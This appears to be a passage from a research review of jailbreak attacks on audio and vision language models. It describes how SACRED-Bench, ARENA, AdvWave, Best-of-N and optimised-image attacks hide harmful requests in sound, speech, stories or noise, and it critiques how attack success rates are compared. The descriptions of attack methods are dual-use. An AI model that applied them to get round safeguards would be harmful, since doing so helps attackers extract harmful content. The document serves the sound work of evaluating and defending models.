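MM-SafetyBench leaks less than the other benchmarks, and text-only training also helped less there. On the larger LLaVA-1.5 model, text-only training brought safe responses to 61%, compared with 88% for training with images. Newer image benchmarks record how well the harm is hidden. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) labels this separately for the text and the image in each test case.

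### SACRED-Bench

Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of Cambridge present the benchmark SACRED-Bench in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (ICML 2026). They cite VLSBench as the model for part of their work on sound.

The attacker in their threat model has no access to gradients, doesn't know the safety mechanisms, and doesn't query the model repeatedly to improve the attack. The attacker can only submit a recording, with or without a typed question, as any customer could. A human listener can hear everything in the recording. The attack succeeds if the model fails to notice that the audio is harmful or gives a harmful response.

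There are three types of recording:

- **Overlapping speech.** A synthetic voice reads a harmful passage, mixed with a harmless passage that GPT-4o wrote to provide an innocent pretext. The harmful passage is less prominent but still intelligible.
- **Harmful sound behind harmless speech.** An ordinary sentence from a public speech collection plays over background sound from online videos with sexual, violent or criminal content.
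- **Multi-speaker dialogue.** GPT-4o rewrites a harmful instruction as a conversation between two people, and a synthesiser gives them different voices. A typed question then refers to something in the conversation without naming it.

The harmful texts come from MM-SafetyBench and two lists of harmful requests for text models, AdvBench and HarmBench. The test set has 400 recordings of overlapping speech. The paper lists 717 dialogues and 1,364 recordings with harmful sound, but its overall averages are correct only if those two numbers are swapped.

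Yang and colleagues use two question formats that measure different failures. For overlapping speech and background sound, they ask a permission question, such as whether the recording is suitable for a small child. The attack succeeds if the model approves, which gives the user false reassurance about a recording they already have. For the dialogues, they ask an open-ended question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the response complied. A response that complies may have given the user help.

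| Model | Overlapping speech | Harmful background sound | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.25% | 88.56% | 63.93% |
| GPT-4o | 73.00% | 99.58% | 53.67% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 49.25% | 93.17% | 84.82% |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.00% | 87.17% | 61.36% |

Attacks using background sound succeeded against every model most of the time. The models' ranking varies with the type of recording. GPT-4o did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on dialogues but much worse on overlapping speech, so a model's overall score depends on how many recordings of each type the benchmark contains.

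The dialogue column somewhat overstates how often the attack produces harmful answers, because Yang and colleagues count every response except a direct refusal as a success, even a confused one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.12 of the 63.93 points were harmful answers and 8.81 were misunderstandings. Even a harmful answer may add little. In an example from the paper, two speakers discuss how to fake reviews for an online shop, and the model mostly lists what they have just said. Repeating bad advice is a failure of safety training, but it doesn't give the attacker new knowledge.

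The success rate of overlapping speech also depends on the mix. Yang and colleagues tried seven mixes on 100 samples, and the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 41% to 61%. They cite these tests to justify their settings, so the design involved some trial and error, which someone using the finished recordings would not need to repeat.

None of the three types clearly fits the first sense of composition. Overlapping speech contains a complete harmful passage. The background sounds come from videos chosen because they were harmful. In the dialogues, the typed question is harmless but the conversation isn't. Yang and colleagues write that "every audio sample in our benchmark is inherently harmful", which is practically the second sense. A permission question about a child comes closest to being an exception, since some recordings might be acceptable for adults and a problem only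 because a child will listen.

### What the ablation compares

Yang and colleagues tested whether combining text and audio makes the dialogue attack more successful. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack succeeded 57.96% of the time with text alone, 65.03% with audio alone, and 78.58% with both. They conclude that the harmless text and the harmful audio reinforce each other.

That conclusion needs different controls. The text-only version gave the model a direct harmful instruction instead of the full attack's harmless question, and the audio-only version used harmful speech. The experiment shows that the dialogue with its indirect question was the most effective of three ways to make a harmful request. It doesn't show how much each part contributed, because it didn't remove one part at a time from the same attack. Measuring the indirect question's contribution would require keeping the dialogue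 and changing only the question, for instance to one that names the harmful subject openly.

Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to refuse more than half of the harmful requests when they were typed as text, while the comparable average for 12 models in JALMBench was 17.0%. Either this model had weak safeguards for text, or the scoring counted attacks as successful too readily. In both cases, the full attack's extra 20.6 points come on top of a high baseline. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

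### Searching for combinations automatically

SACRED-Bench is a fixed set of recordings. *ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new ones. Its controller, a language model trained on 2,000 examples, writes a typed question and either a line of speech or a description of a sound, which a synthesiser turns into a recording. The attempt continues only if Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a separate model that screens inputs or outputs), classifies the typed question alone as safe.

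The system first prompts the target model to identify the sound in the recording, then sends it the typed question with the same recording. If the attempt fails, another model reports whether the target misidentified the sound, refused, or merely described the recording, and the controller revises its attempt accordingly, up to 30 times. At the end, Llama Guard 3 scores the best attempt once. The attempt counts as a success only if the typed question is safe, the target identified the recording correctly, and the answer is unsafe, usable and based on the sound the target identified. This test is stricter than the one SACRED-Bench applies to its dialogues, because it rejects confused answers and bare descriptions of the sound.

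ARENA succeeded on 87.9% of the 520 harmful goals in AdvBench against Audio Flamingo 3, 71.5% against Qwen2-Audio, 68.1% against MiMo-Audio and 75.4% against OpenAI's GPT-Audio. Most of this success came from the search, since without any revision, between 23% and 30% of attempts that passed the text check succeeded against the three open models. Successful attempts also worked on other models 37% to 68% of the time, whereas most of the optimised perturbations that researchers have tried on a second model had little effect on it.

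He and colleagues also report that 96% to 100% of the final typed questions passed the text check. The search uses the same guard model to discard questions that fail, so the figure shows only that one can write harmless-looking questions for nearly every goal in AdvBench, not that a different text filter would pass them.

When He and colleagues kept the wording fixed and synthesised up to 16 versions of the same described sound, stopping at the first that worked, the success rate rose from 49–70% to 85–96% on the three open models. They suggest that a model may interpret two clips with the same description differently. That is plausible, but each new version is also another try, so some of the rise would occur even if all 16 clips were identical and only the model's answers varied.

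ARENA can produce attacks in either sense of composition. It is designed to keep the text harmless, but no one checks the audio separately. The sound of a dangerous event is not itself a harmful request, so when it supplies the missing subject of an innocent-looking question, the harm lies in the combination. When the controller chooses speech instead, the spoken line alone may be harmful enough for a filter to catch. The published success rates don't separate these two cases.

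### Stories, and how the voice tells them

Narrative audio attacks put the harmful request inside a story. In Feng and colleagues' tests on ten open models, this raised the attack success rate from 7.1% for plain spoken requests to 37.6%. Hiding the request among harmless material without a story reached only 16.5%, about the same as speaking a jailbreak prompt openly (17.6%). When the whole attack is in words, hiding the harmful part seems to matter less than providing a pretext for answering.

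Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, ask whether the manner of speaking adds anything. They took DeepInception, a text jailbreak that nests stories inside one another and gives the instructions to authoritative characters, and had a speech synthesiser read it neutrally and in five styles drawn from research on persuasion. The styles ranged from commanding to friendly. These are the results for the AdvBench requests:

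| Model | Typed story | Neutral speech | Five speaking styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4% | 48.1% | 53.7–57.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.2% | 84.0% | 84.4–88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.9% | 56.2% | 76.4–84.6% |

All five styles succeeded more often than neutral speech on GPT-4o Realtime, by 6 to 10 points. The differences on Gemini are small, and three of the styles did slightly worse than neutral speech on average across the three sets of requests that Yu and colleagues used. The size of the effect on Qwen2.5-Omni is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 80.3% for neutral speech. Either way, typed stories worked best on that model. Of the failed spoken attempts, 13.1% were refusals; in the rest, the model stopped early or repeated itself.

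Vocal delivery had almost no effect without the story. When Yu and colleagues had plain harmful requests read in an urgent voice, the success rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. They describe this as an increase of up to 30%, but with 300 requests it amounts to about two more successes on GPT-4o Realtime and four on Gemini. The paper's most quoted figure, 98.26% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, comes from a different attack that rewrites the request over 30 rounds. That attack reached 89.61% with an ordinary voice, so choosing among vocal styles added 8.65 points.

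A story read aloud by one voice only loosely fits the definition of a compositional attack. It resembles the second sense because the context is harmless and the request is harmful, but a transcript would contain both. A safeguard that reads only text would therefore have access to everything in these attacks except the tone of voice.

### Text-bound safeguards as the cause

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures on SACRED-Bench to safeguards that analyse explicit text and miss the rest of the audio scene. They say a model transcribes the harmless sentence well but ignores the background audio.

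Their best evidence is the contrast between overlapping speech and background sound, because both use permission questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 37% of recordings containing harmful words and 89% of those containing harmful sounds. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, the attack success rate fell by 46 points for overlapping speech but only 10 for background sound. The comparison isn't perfect, since the words came from lists of harmful requests and the sounds from video soundtracks, but this difference in subject matter is hard to accept as the only explanation for a 52-point gap.

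But "missing the scene" could mean that the model doesn't detect the sound, or that it detects the sound but draws no conclusion from it. ARENA counts an attack only if the target could describe the recording's contents, so its successes must be of the second kind. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how speech models respond to who is speaking, how and where, also suggests the second explanation. Most models did better when the background was overtly unsafe than when a child was audible. A child's voice is harmless and matters only because an answer suitable for an adult may not suit a child, so this is one of the few audio tests of composition in the first sense. A version of Qwen3-Omni was the exception, scoring 49.3% on the child cases, the best of any model, and 13.8% on unsafe backgrounds. Scores on the overt cases were also low. In a comparison of synthetic and human recordings,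 the average score for unsafe backgrounds was 17.6% and 20.8% respectively.

The proposed cause doesn't explain the dialogues well. Everything harmful in them is spoken in words, so a transcript followed by the typed question would contain the whole attack. Feng and colleagues classify SACRED-Bench's dialogues with the stories, as a way of reframing a request. Text safeguards are weak against such reframing even when they have the full text. Typed stories succeeded 86% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and speaking them in a neutral voice made little difference. SACRED-Bench therefore most likely exposes at least two weaknesses: models give too little weight to sounds that aren't speech, and fiction or reported conversation in any medium easily persuades them to comply with harmful requests.

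One way to separate these would be to give a model the same content as text, with the dialogue transcribed and the background sound described. If the safeguards only work on text, the attacks should then mostly fail. Yang and colleagues did not try this, but Hu and colleagues tried something similar, replacing the images in 200 VLSBench cases with captions. Safe responses rose from 16.0% to 22.5% on Qwen2-VL and fell from 17.0% to 11.5% on InternVL2.5. Even with the whole scene available as text, both models still answered unsafely more than three-quarters of the time.

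## Attacks that fit neither description: access, search and where the harm lies

Many published attacks fit neither of the common descriptions of the two families, white-box noise and black-box composition. Each description combines the attacker's access to the model, the search method and where the harm lies, which vary independently.

Attacks also differ in access, search and carrier. Access is what the attacker can get out of the model, which ranges from all the weights, through the encoder's weights alone, to only the responses that any customer sees. Search is how many versions of the attack the attacker tries, and whether the attacker uses failures to choose the next attempt. The carrier is whatever gets the attack past the model's refusals, which can be the signal, the manner of speaking, the words or a combination of parts. The carrier need not contain the harmful request. In many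 signal attacks, a voice reads out the full request, and the noise only makes the model less likely to refuse.

The definition of a perturbation attack turns on search and that of a compositional attack on where the harm lies. Neither mentions access.

### Plain edits and Best-of-N

The simplest attack that fits neither description is a harmful request played slightly faster or at a higher pitch, which involves no optimisation and no parts to combine. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested many such edits to spoken requests one at a time, including echo, background noise and changes of accent. None raised the attack success rate by more than about five percentage points.

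Peng and colleagues tested a similar set of edits, with 18 altered versions of each recording. The success rate rose only from 3.3% to 5.7% on GPT-4o-Audio and from 5.7% to 9.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It rose much more on some open models, from 20.7% to 69.5% on SpeechGPT and from 58.9% to 97.6% on LLaMA-Omni. Eighteen versions also give an attacker 18 chances, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one edit.

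Best-of-N turns such edits into an attack by trying them repeatedly. It applies a random combination of changes to speed, pitch, volume and background sound, sends the result to the model, and has GPT-4o judge whether the response is harmful. If it is harmless, the method tries a new random combination, up to 7,200 times per request in the audio tests. Hughes and colleagues then checked the flagged responses by hand. The method uses no gradients or probabilities and does not use the results of earlier tries. It still succeeded on more than half of the requests for each of the four audio models they tested. Whether it is a perturbation attack depends on whether random sampling counts as numerical search.

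Luck plays a large part in Best-of-N's success. When Hughes and colleagues replayed recordings that had already jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model gave a harmful response only 15% of the time on average, and the median was about 2%. Applying the same edits again produced files that sounded identical but worked only about 10% of the time. Of 480 random combinations of edits, none worked on more than 4% of requests. But the edits also help. After 500 tries, Best-of-N had succeeded on three times as many requests as repeating the unedited recording on GPT-4o, and nearly five times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The most likely explanation is that random edits make the model's responses more varied, so a harmful one turns up sooner.

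Hughes and colleagues also tried to guide the search towards one combination of edits that would work on many requests. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which samples many combinations and shifts towards those that do best, but the success rate did not rise as the search went on. Another method, which added edits one at a time, improved results on the requests it was tuned on but not on new ones. The researchers suggest that the model's probabilities might guide such a search better than a record of successes and failures alone. Access therefore affects how efficiently an attacker can search, though it doesn't determine how much they search.

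Attackers can also combine words with edits to the signal, in which case neither label describes the whole attack. Hughes and colleagues put a spoken introduction, written and refined by GPT-4o, before each request in Best-of-N, which randomly edits the signal. With the introduction, Best-of-N needed only 31 tries on Gemini 1.5 Pro to match what had previously taken 6,000. On Gemini 1.5 Flash it needed 24.

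In a small test of composition, the same team paired sounds of explosions or gunfire with a typed question about what was making the noise. The Gemini 1.5 models refused, and the team concluded that such attacks did not look very promising. ARENA later succeeded on most of its goals with attacks that included this kind of pairing, but most of that success came from repeated revision. The models and wording also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a few unrevised attempts are not enough to judge a type of attack.

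### The two modes of AdvWave

*AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) presents two quite different attacks under one name. The white-box mode is a gradient-based perturbation attack. It leaves the spoken request unchanged and appends a short sound, which the search shapes to resemble a car horn or other city noise.

The white-box mode also adapts the target response to the model. SpeechGPT, for example, often repeats a question before answering it, so a fixed target such as "Sure!" can be hard to reach. Kang and colleagues instead derive the target from the way the model answers a harmless request of the same form. On 520 harmful requests, a judge found that the attack worked 60.3% of the time on SpeechGPT, 88.4% on Qwen2-Audio and 75.1% on LLaMA-Omni. LLaMA-Omni complied with 52.3% of the spoken requests even without the attack.

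In the black-box mode, a language model rewrites the request, a speech synthesiser reads it aloud, and a judge scores the response. The language model uses that score to write the next version, within a limit of 30 queries. This process optimises the words, which carry the harm, and not the sound, so the attack amounts to a text jailbreak read aloud. Against GPT-4o's speech interface, it succeeded on an average of 99.4% of requests across 11 categories of harm, compared with 8.2% for plain spoken requests. Perturbations that Kang and colleagues had optimised on SpeechGPT did poorly against the same interface.

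The most prominent figure in JALMBench, an average success rate of 96.2% for AdvWave, comes from the black-box mode on 12 models, so it does not measure the white-box mode. Peng and colleagues ran the white-box mode on only three models, and they did not require the added sound to be inconspicuous because that requirement lowers the success rate.

| Model | Plain spoken request | AdvWave, white-box | AdvWave, black-box |
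|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 82.9% | 96.7% |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 72.4% | 83.3% |
| Average | 29.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |

The attack with less access did better on all three models. Part of its lead may come from the scoring, because the same version of GPT-4o, with the same scoring instructions, both guided its rewriting and judged whether the final response counted as a success. The white-box search aimed at a target response, without guidance from GPT-4o.

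Peng and colleagues nevertheless treat AdvWave's results as evidence that safety training fails under "direct signal-level manipulations". They class AdvWave as an "audio-originated" attack, along with Best-of-N, the 18 plain edits, and a compositional attack that moves one harmful word from a typed request into the audio. Their "text-transferred" group includes an attack in which GPT-4 writes 40 persuasive versions of each request for a synthesiser to read. This attack closely resembles AdvWave's black-box mode, except that no feedback guides the writing.

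With spoken input, the four audio-originated attacks average 71.2% success and the four text-transferred ones 44.3%, but reclassifying AdvWave as text-transferred shrinks the gap from 27 points to 8. Success tracks the number of versions or rounds per request more closely than it tracks the grouping. The three attacks with 30 or more each average between 89% and 96%, and the five with 18 or fewer each average between 22% and 54%. This pattern is a good reason to record search separately, although eight attacks that differ in many other ways can't establish the cause.

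### Optimised noise without gradients

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, attack images with estimated gradients instead of computed ones. Their method, ZO-SPSA, changes all the pixels at once, adding a small random pattern to the image and then subtracting the same pattern from it, and compares the losses:

$$\hat{g}_i=\frac{L(x+h\Delta)-L(x-h\Delta)}{2h\Delta_i}$$

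Here $x$ is the image, $\Delta$ is the random pattern, $h$ is a small number that scales the pattern, and $\hat{g}_i$ is the estimated slope for pixel $i$. The loss $L$ falls as the harmful target text becomes more likely. One step needs only two evaluations of $L$, however many pixels the image has.

The estimate is crude because every pixel shares the same difference in loss. The attack uses only the sign of each slope, so each step moves the image along the random pattern or against it, whichever lowers the loss. Enough of these steps can make the attack effective. Guan and colleagues allowed 50,000 evaluations, which took between 10 and 30 hours on one processor, depending on the model.

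With no limit on the noise, ZO-SPSA succeeded on 83% of 100 harmful requests against InstructBLIP, 73% against LLaVA and 60% against MiniGPT-4, as graded by hand. ZO-SPSA works without gradients, and on MiniGPT-4 it was slightly less effective than an earlier white-box attack. Across four kinds of harm and four noise limits, it did better in four of the 16 comparisons, worse in ten and equally well in two.

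Guan and colleagues describe the attack as black-box because it relies only on inputs and outputs, but its loss depends on the probability that the model gives to harmful sentences chosen in advance. A chat service normally doesn't report the probability of a sentence the user chooses, so this attacker needs more access than a customer gets. All three models in the experiments are open, and anyone running them can read those probabilities. The results show that noise can be optimised without gradients, but not that an attacker could do so through an ordinary chat window.

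"Black-box" can also describe an attack that was optimised on one model and transferred to another. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, report that their optimised image jailbreaks several other models, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP, "in a black-box manner". Schaeffer and colleagues later found such transfer to be rare. An attack described only as black-box might therefore require the target's responses alone, its probabilities, or a suitable stand-in model.

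### An optimised image in a compositional attack

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) rightly call their attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* compositional, because it splits a harmful request into a vague typed question and an image that supplies the missing subject. Since a person or a filter could easily spot a picture of a forbidden object, they start from a harmless picture or random noise and use gradients to adjust it until CLIP, a widely used image encoder, gives it nearly the same vector as the forbidden picture. The attack needs CLIP's weights, which are public, but no access to the language model.

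Three human annotators assessed the responses. The disguised images worked best when they matched pictures showing both the object and its name, succeeding 87.0% of the time on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. When Shayegani and colleagues instead matched the images to CLIP's text embedding of the harmful phrase, fewer than 1% of attempts worked. CLIP places images and text in separate regions of its vector space, and the researchers suspect that an image pushed towards the text region no longer resembles anything the model has learned to interpret.

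In this attack, splitting the request gets the model to answer, while the optimisation hides the object from people and filters. An attacker who didn't care about concealment could presumably send the original picture, since the encoder would produce almost the same vector. That would be a black-box attack with no search, much like those in MM-SafetyBench. Zini and colleagues used the same kind of search on encoders, but only to make models misdescribe photographs. Knowing the search method is therefore not enough to tell whether an attack is compositional, or even a jailbreak.

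### A taxonomy in four layers

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues published the most systematic classification of audio attacks so far. They sort attacks into four layers by where each intervenes between the sound and the model's answer.

Semantic attacks change the words, for example by putting the request into a story or role (narrative framing). Acoustic attacks change how the speaker sounds, for example through accent, emotion or age. Signal attacks alter the waveform with optimised perturbations or ordinary processing such as compression and speed changes. Embedding attacks target the model's internal representations. One such attack searches for a sequence of speech tokens that bypasses the model's safety training, then synthesises audio from it.

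These layers mostly describe the carrier, and they do it better than the two-family contrast because they have an obvious place for plain edits and separate the manner of speaking from the waveform. Feng and colleagues also ran Best-of-N in two of the layers. Varying the voice succeeded on 45.8% of requests and varying the waveform on 22.3%. Both had the same access and 20 tries per request, so the difference must come from what varied between tries. But the acoustic version, which varied the voice, also translated requests into other languages. Only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English, so some of the effect may come from the words.

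The layers don't cover search or access. Feng and colleagues sensibly treat the amount of search as something to report alongside the success rate, but the success rates they compare between layers still reflect different amounts of search. Each semantic attack had one try per request, while Best-of-N had 20. Narrative framing took about 12 seconds per request to prepare and run, and the acoustic search took about 75.

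AdvWave doesn't fit neatly into one layer either. Feng and colleagues list it as an optimised signal attack, which suits its white-box mode. But on models that use discrete tokens, that mode starts by searching for speech tokens, and a similar search is the reason another attack is placed in the embedding layer. AdvWave's black-box mode belongs in the semantic layer.

Combinations are the main omission from these layers. SACRED-Bench's multi-speaker dialogues fit reasonably well under narrative framing, because the request is still there in the words. But the same benchmark's recordings of harmful background sound have no natural place, because the harm doesn't come from the words, the speaker's voice or any distortion of the speech. A harmless typed question that becomes harmful only with a particular sound has no natural place either. Each layer describes a change at one point in the path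 from sound to answer, whereas these attacks depend on how the model relates one part of the input to another.

The table below classifies the attacks by access, search and carrier. "Responses" means that the attacker sees only the model's answers. Attacks with this level of access use every kind of carrier, and their search ranges from none to thousands of tries. Comparing attacks that differ mainly in one column, such as a single edit and Best-of-N, is more informative than comparing attacks that differ in all three.

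| Attack | Access | Search | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edit of pitch or speed | Responses | None | Signal |
| Best-of-N | Responses | Random, up to 7,200 tries | Signal |
| Best-of-N with varied voices | Responses | Random, 20 tries | Manner of speaking, often with translated words |
| AdvWave, white-box | All weights | Guided by gradients | Signal |
| AdvWave, black-box | Responses | Guided by a judge's scores, up to 30 queries | Words |
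| ZO-SPSA | Probabilities of chosen text | Guided by estimated slopes, 50,000 evaluations | Signal |
| *Jailbreak in pieces* | Image encoder's weights | Guided by gradients | Combination, with one part disguised |
| SACRED-Bench dialogues | Responses | None on the target model | Words, split between speech and text |
| ARENA | Responses | Guided by feedback, up to 30 revisions | Combination or spoken words |

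## What an attack success rate measures

Two attacks can have very different published success rates even if neither is better, because researchers differ in how many tries they allow and what they count as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when such rates can be meaningfully compared. Their examples come from text models, but the argument applies equally to audio.

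### From a percentage to a claim

Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. These percentages describe one experiment. Anyone who concludes that the new jailbreak is better assumes that the result extends to untested requests and that the percentage reflects what "better" means. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. Doctors would dismiss the result if the trial had measured survival after two years for one drug and three years for the other, however many patients took part. They argue that comparisons with this kind of flaw are common in red-teaming studies.

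A measured success rate is therefore an estimate, and statisticians call the exact quantity that it is meant to estimate the estimand. For jailbreaks, a threat model fixes the estimand. It has three parts: a success criterion, which defines the responses that count as harmful; a distribution of goals, meaning the range of harmful requests of interest and how common each is; and the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources. For an attack with one try per request, the estimand is

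$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s\big(L(\tau(P)),\,P\big)=1\,\big]$$

Here $P$ is a request drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $\tau(P)$ is the attacker's version of it, $L(\tau(P))$ is the model's response, and $s$ is 1 if that response meets the success criterion. Researchers can't observe $\alpha$ directly, so they estimate it using a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge in place of $s$.

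Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if their estimands, the quantities they are meant to estimate, are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence. Testing more requests narrows the margin of error but doesn't help meet either condition.

A list of requests can be invalid because some of them aren't harmful. In a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI providers' usage policies, and reported very high success rates for political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two.

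Peng and colleagues dealt with this problem in JALMBench by removing harmless requests by hand. They also compared topics. The average success rate across models and attacks was 41% for hate and harassment and considerably higher for misinformation, so they advise developers to concentrate on less explicit harms. One request for a fake news article succeeded 67% of the time, and one for a hateful political speech succeeded 18% of the time. But nobody has checked that the requests on different topics are equally difficult, so the gap between topics may come from how people happened to write them.

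### How the number of tries changes the estimand

Most studies count a request as a success if any try works. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A request that succeeds 1% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and a 98% chance in 392 tries, even though its chance on each try is still 1%.

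In 2023, Huang and colleagues presented an attack that leaves the request unchanged and alters only the settings that control how the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 89% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, against 31% for GCG, a gradient-based search for a text suffix. But GCG's rate was based on one response per request, while the new attack's was based on the most promising of 392, which a separate model picked from eight responses at each of 49 settings. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival with three-year survival. They suggest that a fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its search had worked.

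Chouldechova and colleagues make the same criticism of the comparison by Chu and colleagues, which allowed each jailbreak about 50 tries but gave the unaltered requests only one. They sent the 160 unaltered requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, which makes word choice unusually random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the unaltered requests with a single try, 88% for the best jailbreak on this model, and less than 60% for most of the others. Repeating an unaltered request may therefore work about as well as some elaborate attacks.

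That 83% probably overstates the rate of harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues replaced the original study's judge with a classifier released by Huang and colleagues, and later work casts doubt on that classifier. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 unaltered requests to the same Llama model 100 times, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. The classifier from Huang and colleagues gave a success rate of 80%, a check for stock refusal phrases gave 100%, and a larger language model with detailed scoring instructions gave 50%. An informal reading by hand put the rate at about 42%. Some of the responses that passed the weaker checks were incoherent text containing words from the request.

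The number of tries still greatly affects the success rate. With one try per request, the same model had succeeded on none of the 50 requests by any of the three automated measures.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

The attempt budget (the number of tries an attack is allowed per request) can also change which attack looks stronger. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 11 text attacks and counted every response from the target model as one call. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a language model to search for better prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for the text version of Best-of-N. An attacker who can make 100 calls would do better with Best-of-N, which succeeded on 96.0% of requests at that budget, compared with 91.5% for TAP.

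Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on the model Vicuna. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception, which uses nested stories, succeeded 32% of the time with one response. When each attack had up to five responses, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. Going from 25 responses to five also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

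Calls to the target are a convenient unit, but they leave out the attacker's other work. In the *Fair ASR* tests, ReNeLLM needed the fewest target calls, averaging 3.9 per request, but it also made many calls to a second model that rewrote the prompts. The problem is greater for perturbation attacks, because someone who optimises a recording on a private copy of a model may run that copy hundreds of times and then send the finished recording to the target once. That attack is one try if only target calls are counted, and several hundred if runs of the private copy are included.

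The effect of a bigger budget also can't be worked out from an average success rate, because the formula above applies to a single request with a fixed $p$, and $p$ varies between requests. The table shows three imaginary sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 1% for a single try.

| How the 1% is spread over requests | At least one success in 20 tries | At least one success in 392 tries |
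|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 18% | 98% |
| Most are below 1%, some well above | 17% | 80% |
| One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

The middle row uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this distribution to predict success at large budgets from results at small ones. If the curve has parameters $a$ and $b$, and $B$ is the beta function, the predicted success rate is

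$$1-\frac{B(a,\,b+K)}{B(a,\,b)}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=99$, as in the table, this simplifies to $K/(K+99)$.

Real requests may be closer to the bottom row. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every try, others rarely, and many never in 100 tries. A single beta distribution didn't fit these success rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that about 20% of single tries succeeded against the larger Llama 2 chat model at most temperatures. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had practically none. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries therefore rose, although the average over single tries hardly changed. Huang and colleagues had taken such results as evidence that certain settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues instead attribute most of the gain to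 combining varied responses with many tries.

### JALMBench's results by attack

JALMBench used the same requests and judge throughout, which avoids many of the usual inconsistencies, but it did not give the attacks the same number of tries. The table lists the results for spoken or partly spoken attacks.

| Attack | Tries per request | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
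| Plain spoken request | 1 | 21.5% | 3.3–58.9% |
| Nested story (DeepInception) | 1 | 21.8% | 1.2–39.4% |
| Stock jailbreak template (DAN) | 1 | 22.8% | 0.0–72.4% |
| One harmful word spelled aloud, the rest typed | 1 | 45.4% | 0.8–93.9% |
| Examples of harmful answers placed first | 3 | 42.3% | 0.0–98.4% |
| Audio edits | 18 | 54.2% | 5.7–97.6% |
| Persuasive rewording | 40 | 90.4% | 82.9–95.9% |
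| Best-of-N | 600 | 88.9% | 65.4–99.6% |
| AdvWave, black-box | Up to 30, with feedback | 96.2% | 83.3–100.0% |

These averages match the results for individual models, but the paper's comparison of defences lists several of them under the wrong attacks. For example, it gives 88.9% for the spelled-out word, which would make an attack with one try look as strong as Best-of-N with 600 tries.

The number of tries can't explain the whole ranking, because persuasive rewording did slightly better than Best-of-N with a fifteenth of the tries. Peng and colleagues also report the average number of rounds each attack needed to succeed: 4.3 for AdvWave, 12.7 for persuasion and 57.7 for Best-of-N. AdvWave evidently gets more out of each try, as one would expect of an attack that learns from its failures. We can't tell from these figures how it would compare with the spelled-out word if both had one try,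 or if both had 30.

The spelled-out word attack and the plain request had the same budget, so they are the easiest to compare. The attack's average success rate is more than twice as high, but it did worse than the plain request on four models, including all three that use discrete audio tokens. Some of those models may have failed to put the letters together.

Large attack budgets also make models look alike. With 18 audio edits, the attack succeeded 11.8% of the time on DiVA and 69.5% on SpeechGPT. With Best-of-N's 600 combinations, the rates were 85.3% and 81.3%. The edits weren't identical in the two tests, so the budget may not be the only reason the gap shrank. Still, the smaller test is much more useful for choosing between these models, unless the expected attackers are very persistent.

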